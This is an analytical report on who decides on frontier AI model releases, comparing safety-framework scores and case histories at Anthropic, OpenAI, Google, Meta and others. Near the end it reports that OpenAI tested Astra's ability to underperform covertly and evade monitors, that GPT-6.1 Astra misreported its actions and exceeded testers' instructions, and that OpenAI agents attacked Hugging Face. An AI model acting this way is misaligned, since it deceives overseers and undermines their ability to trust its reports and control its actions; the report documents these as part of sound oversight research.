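The July indicator measured whether a company had "clearly defined risk owners for every key risk identified and tracked". Companies did not have to give the owners' names or job titles, or show that the owners had any say over a release. At that time xAI had published only its February 2025 draft, in which it said it intended to designate owners and gave three areas as examples. The graders seem to have treated this plan as a nearly complete set of owners.

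SaferAI's scale makes it easy to mistake a score for a rating of what a company does in practice. A score of 75% means that implementation "appears thorough with minor gaps remaining", but the graders read only the framework. A company that had appointed its risk owners and a company that only planned to could publish the same sentence and receive the same score.

By August 2025, xAI had changed its wording to imply that the owners already existed, but it had removed the three examples. Its score fell 50 points to 25%, even though it had apparently moved from planning appointments to making them. The missing examples probably explain much of the drop, although the graders may also have become stricter. Either way, the score depended on how much detail xAI published, and outsiders had no way to check whether it had appointed anyone.

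Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework promises. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite promising to share its test results. Outsiders could notice the missing model card, but they could not have noticed a missing risk owner because xAI had never said who its risk owners were.

Scoring intentions still has some value. A published promise gives employees and regulators something to hold the company to, and a public score may encourage companies to make clearer promises. But a company can also raise its score just by adding a sentence that assigns an owner to each risk.

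### How a council scores against an officer

OpenAI scored 0% for an executive risk officer, but it has a Safety Advisory Group that handles catastrophic risk, for which it scored 90% on a separate indicator for committees that advise management. Anthropic scored 10% on that indicator. The two indicators have equal weight, so OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic on the pair.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also an awkward fit for the indicator that made the office well known. That indicator belongs to the group on advice and challenge, which covers people who question management's decisions, but the officer makes those decisions jointly with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the office was meant to decide or to advise.

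Google DeepMind also scored 90% for an advisory committee in July 2025, although its framework mentioned its three councils only as examples. Stelling and colleagues lowered the score after the company removed the councils' names. The lower score reflects a loss of transparency, and the company may not have changed how it works.

The indicator on go/no-go decisions is the closest to a measure of who can release a model. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 at 75% on it. Anthropic and Amazon received the same score even though Anthropic's framework gives this decision to two specific offices and Amazon's refers only to "senior leadership".

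Cohere scored only 10% on this indicator, even though its chief executive has delegated "the final authority" over whether a product is safe and ready to the company's Chief Scientist. That clause assigns the release decision to a named office more clearly than those of most larger companies do. The low score presumably reflects the rest of the protocol, since the indicator also covers the criteria for deciding, so the score is less useful than the clause for identifying who is responsible.

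### METR's comparison: accountability everywhere

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Cohere's clause, among others, and compares the same twelve companies without ranking them. METR checked each framework for nine common elements. It found accountability in all twelve frameworks but capability thresholds in only nine.

METR defines accountability as the intention to set up internal and external oversight, and it counts sharing safety information with outsiders as part of external oversight. Its evidence for Google DeepMind is a passage about sharing information with governments and other outside organisations, not about who approves a model inside the company. For xAI, it quotes the clause on risk owners and a list of emergency steps that the company "may" take. METR finds that all twelve frameworks address accountability, but under this definition several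 could do so without assigning the release decision to anyone.

The quotations are more useful than the count because they show that some smaller developers are quite specific:

- Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision on risks to its board or the board's risk management committee.
- G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members, whom it lists by job title. They include the general counsel and the head of technology risk.
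- Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promises to appoint a member of staff to report to its board every quarter on how it is carrying out its policy.

These companies may find it easier to be specific because they face fewer difficult launches. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about ambitious promises from companies outside the frontier.

### The AI Safety Index in 2026

The Future of Life Institute published two more editions of its *AI Safety Index* by the end of July 2026. The winter edition (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025 and graded eight companies (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). The summer edition (2026) added the French company Mistral and used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

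| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
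| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The 2026 edition does not score the executive risk officer or risk owners separately. Risk ownership is now part of one of the four indicators behind the safety frameworks grade. SaferAI supplied the indicators and evidence for that grade, and the institute's panel of seven experts assigned it. Each expert could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute publishes only the average. The last column mostly concerns company structure and whistleblower protection, so a good grade there reveals little about who approves a model.

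The institute advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and said it was unclear which internal body could stop a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. These findings contrast sharply with the 75% score for risk owners a year earlier.

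### How the Chinese companies got their grades

Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute said their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. It gave the same explanation for DeepSeek, which received an F, so regulation alone can't account for the difference in grades.

SaferAI's study grades only published frameworks, so it leaves out Chinese companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a framework. Of the ten leading Chinese developers, the 2026 index grades only Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A D- for one of them does not show that its rules are weaker than those of Tencent or ByteDance, which have no grade.

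A company can influence its grade by answering the institute's questionnaire, which has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had responded for every earlier edition of the index. The institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it, and can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

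### Which documents did the assessors grade?

At least five of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded are now out of date. Anthropic has published five versions since version 2.2, the one SaferAI graded, as METR's *Published company policies* shows. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published new versions. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Amazon does not appear to have replaced its original document.

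SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the study's figures should not be treated as current. Some of the new frameworks would probably score differently on the two indicators. Meta's 0% for an executive risk officer dates from before its framework mentioned the Director of Alignment and Risk, a role similar to the one the indicator was meant to reward.

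Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index. In its summary of Meta's progress, the institute credited payments to people who report dangerous flaws and more detailed work on identifying risks, but did not mention the director.

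## Who was seen to decide when a model came near a danger threshold?

Companies have mostly announced these decisions in their own name. The clearest exception is OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when the company said its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had made a recommendation and its leadership had made the final decision, but did not name the people involved. Anthropic's announcements use "we" and "our", but its policy limits the decision to two people.

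Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told reporters why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mark Zuckerberg described a delay at Meta. Both clearly knew about the decisions, but their statements do not show that either of them made one.

The public evidence is also incomplete because companies choose what to publish. A company that drops a model before outsiders have heard of it may never announce the decision. When a company writes "we decided", one executive may have signed a form that outsiders will never see, so a statement that names no decision-maker does not show that there wasn't one.

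The best-documented cases are at Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Date | Model | Decision | Credited in the announcement | Responsible under the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Apply ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | "We" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treat as High in biology and chemistry | "We" | SAG, then chief executive or designee |
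| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for automating AI research | "Our determination" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | "We" | SAG, then chief executive or designee |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Release with new safeguards | SAG and "OpenAI leadership" | Chief executive or designee, advised by the SAG |
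| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Do not release | OpenAI | Chief executive or designee, advised by the SAG |

### Anthropic: two decisions under the same rules

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model crossed that threshold.

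Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. Dario Amodei was chief executive, and the company had announced Jared Kaplan as the officer seven months earlier, so they were the two decision-makers if Kaplan still held the post. This case comes closer to identifying individuals than any other in the table.

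Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the security part of the ASL-3 standard easier to meet. Previously, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. The board had to approve the change. The same two people probably proposed it and then judged whether the company met the relaxed standard.

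In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches when it can fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Version 2.2 was still in force, so "our determination" should again have meant that of the chief executive and the officer.

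The evidence left them a lot of room for judgment. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Because version 2.2 put the burden of proof on staff, two people with stricter standards could have reached the opposite finding from the same evidence.

The finding probably made less practical difference than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as the finding, so it did work similar to what crossing the threshold would have required.

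### ChatGPT agent: High as a precaution

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a model that could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser and connect to a user's files. OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The company had not done so before.

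OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it adopted the safeguards without determining whether the model had reached the threshold.

With a precautionary rating, nobody has to settle a dispute like the one between the two biologists at Larkfield, the invented company from the first section. But such a rating reveals less about how a company makes decisions. The announcement would read the same whether the SAG agreed at once that it could not exclude the danger or its chair had to settle a dispute between members who thought the model was safe and members who didn't.

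### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI went from a suspicion about Astra to a formal rating in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. It quickly paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and The Next Web noted later that month that the company had not said who made the decision.

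Accounts of the rating differed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company as saying it had already determined that the model presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also described the model to reporters that day as having met the threshold. The SAG may have made its finding before the company was ready to publish it, or the company may have spoken loosely in the briefing. OpenAI published the designation on 1 September.

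#### What did someone have to judge?

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The evidence on Astra was strong, but it did not automatically settle whether the model had reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no technical advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher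 privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. It tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

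Someone had to decide whether successes against a few well-protected systems counted as "many", or whether the second condition applied. A decision-maker who wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's results. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. This is some evidence that the process could produce an inconvenient finding, although the company attributed the decision only to "we".

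The same system card contains two less prominent findings that OpenAI also attributed to "we". The first was that Astra fell short of High in AI self-improvement. It found and fixed about 78% of 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which the company said was below its warning level.

The second finding was that Astra was not Critical in biology. None of its scores on four tests reached the warning level, but OpenAI admitted that the level was hard to set for three of them. OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set those levels. The people who set them may have influenced the rating as much as the people who interpreted the scores.

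They also had to consider whether the model could manipulate the tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide this from the company's monitors, and concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This gave the SAG a reason to be less confident in any finding that the model fell below a threshold, although it did not show that Astra had underperformed in the safety tests.

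#### Who approved the release?

Astra's launch is the only case in the table where the company's announcement credits a particular body. OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report had informed "our Safety Advisory Group’s recommendation and OpenAI leadership’s determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

This matches the company's framework. Both the SAG and the leadership appear to have thought the safeguards were sufficient, although OpenAI did not publish the SAG's recommendation. Sam Altman probably approved the release, but he could have delegated the decision.

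A casual reader could easily miss this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published on the same day, does not mention the SAG or the leadership's determination. Altman also used "we" in his post about the model. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quoted him as writing that "we believe caution is warranted". As chief executive, he had reason to speak for the company whether or not he had personally approved the launch.

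Whoever made the decision accepted a measurable risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the model's protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had other protections, including filters and monitoring, so the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. Larkfield's chief executive still had to weigh this kind of figure.

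OpenAI released Astra broadly with protections against harmful cyber requests, but initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

OpenAI soon rated a second model as Critical. This was GPT-6 Cyber, built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* attributed the rating to the company and reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone had to decide that the benefits of giving security researchers this ability were worth the danger that a customer would misuse it.

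#### Who can stop and restart training?

OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Forlini, it was the first time the company had paused parts of development because of safety concerns. Pachocki explained the pause to reporters, but the company did not say he had ordered it.

The decision to restart deserves as much attention as the decision to pause. On 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. Someone must have judged that the requirements were adequate and that staff had met them, but the company again described the restart as something "we" did.

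OpenAI has been more precise about what should happen when its monitors detect a possible problem during training or testing. The monitors should alert internal safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. If those teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the work.

This rule gives working teams a clear duty to stop something dangerous without waiting for the chief executive. It also sensibly makes a pause the default when there is uncertainty. But it covers only alarms during training and testing, so it gives them no veto over a product launch.

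### GPT-6.1 Astra: who decided not to release it?

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, before OpenAI announced it. In August, The Next Web had suggested that a useful test of OpenAI's safety process would be whether the company announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it.

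Jain gave the main public explanation. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users accurately what it had done. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it also went beyond testers' requests without checking back for further instructions.

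These reasons concern the model's behaviour, and Jain did not cite a new capability threshold. An agent that can break into well-protected systems is much more worrying if it also exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. But OpenAI has not published a numerical limit on this behaviour. Jain acknowledged that safety and alignment decisions involve "a trade-off", so someone had to decide how much deception and overreach the company would accept.

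As head of safety, Jain was in a good position to recommend against the launch. Altman could have decided himself, accepted Jain's recommendation or designated Jain to decide.

There may not even have been a formal refusal. If safety staff concluded that a model was not ready, they could have sent it back for more work without asking leadership to approve or reject a launch. A company can therefore hold back a model without anyone using the power its framework assigns. Decisions to release are easier to trace because someone eventually has to allow the launch.

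### Google and Meta: an alert and a delay

Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the corresponding Critical Capability Level. The warning meant that a more dangerous model might follow soon.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, then in force, required a governance body to approve a response plan after such an alert. At least one body should therefore have considered the Gemini case, but the framework did not specify which. The alert came at an earlier stage than the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Astra, because Google had found the model still below the dangerous level.

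Nor is it clear who approved the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, which Koray Kavukcuoglu announced in September 2026.

Meta's case is harder to interpret. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down, and it supported his argument by suggesting that a company could hold back a model without outside pressure or a shared pause.

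Under Meta's current framework, the Chief AI Officer approves deployments and Zuckerberg has no stated role. The Chief AI Officer may have delayed the model and told Zuckerberg afterwards, or Zuckerberg may have ordered the delay himself. His willingness to discuss the delay publicly shows that he was prepared to defend it, but is weak evidence that he ordered it.

"Safety and security concerns" could also refer to problems other than reaching a catastrophic-risk threshold, such as a flaw that exposed users' data. The phrase does not show that Meta rated the model high or critical, so it is unclear whether the two officers' joint decision on risk levels contributed to the delay.

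### Ordinary releases at xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

Most models are released without a public alarm. When xAI released one of these, Grok 4 Fast, in September 2025, it attributed its finding of low overall risk only to "we". Outsiders could compare the test results with the numerical limits then in xAI's framework, but the overall finding still depended on someone's judgment.

Amazon found its Nova Premier model safe for public release in 2025, after an evaluation that included outside testers. Amazon's rules required a special report to its security chief and two other recipients only if a test result exceeded a threshold. The company's safety finding does not identify who approved the launch.

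Microsoft does not appear to have announced a delay to one of its own models because of a catastrophic risk. Its framework allows delegation, so outsiders may not know whether an Executive Officer reviewed an ordinary release, even if the release fully complied with the framework.

### Has anyone publicly overruled a safety recommendation?

No one is publicly known to have overruled a more junior person's or group's recommendation in any of these model decisions. In Astra's case, OpenAI's wording suggests that the SAG and the leadership agreed. In the other cases, the companies have not published enough about the recommendation to compare it with the final decision.

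The nearest example to a company releasing a model against a formal recommendation is Devin Kim's allegation that his supervisor at xAI rejected safeguards he wanted. That would be an internal dispute about safeguards, and Kim has not shown that xAI released a particular model against such a recommendation.

If a safety group opposed a launch and the chief executive went ahead anyway, the company would have little reason to publish the group's advice, because doing so would help critics and could help people who later sued. The absence of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that executives usually follow safety advice.

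Conversely, a chief executive who fears a scandal might hold back a model that a safety group considers acceptable. Jain's explanation of why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with a unanimous decision, a narrow one, or a decision by Altman to be more cautious than his advisers.
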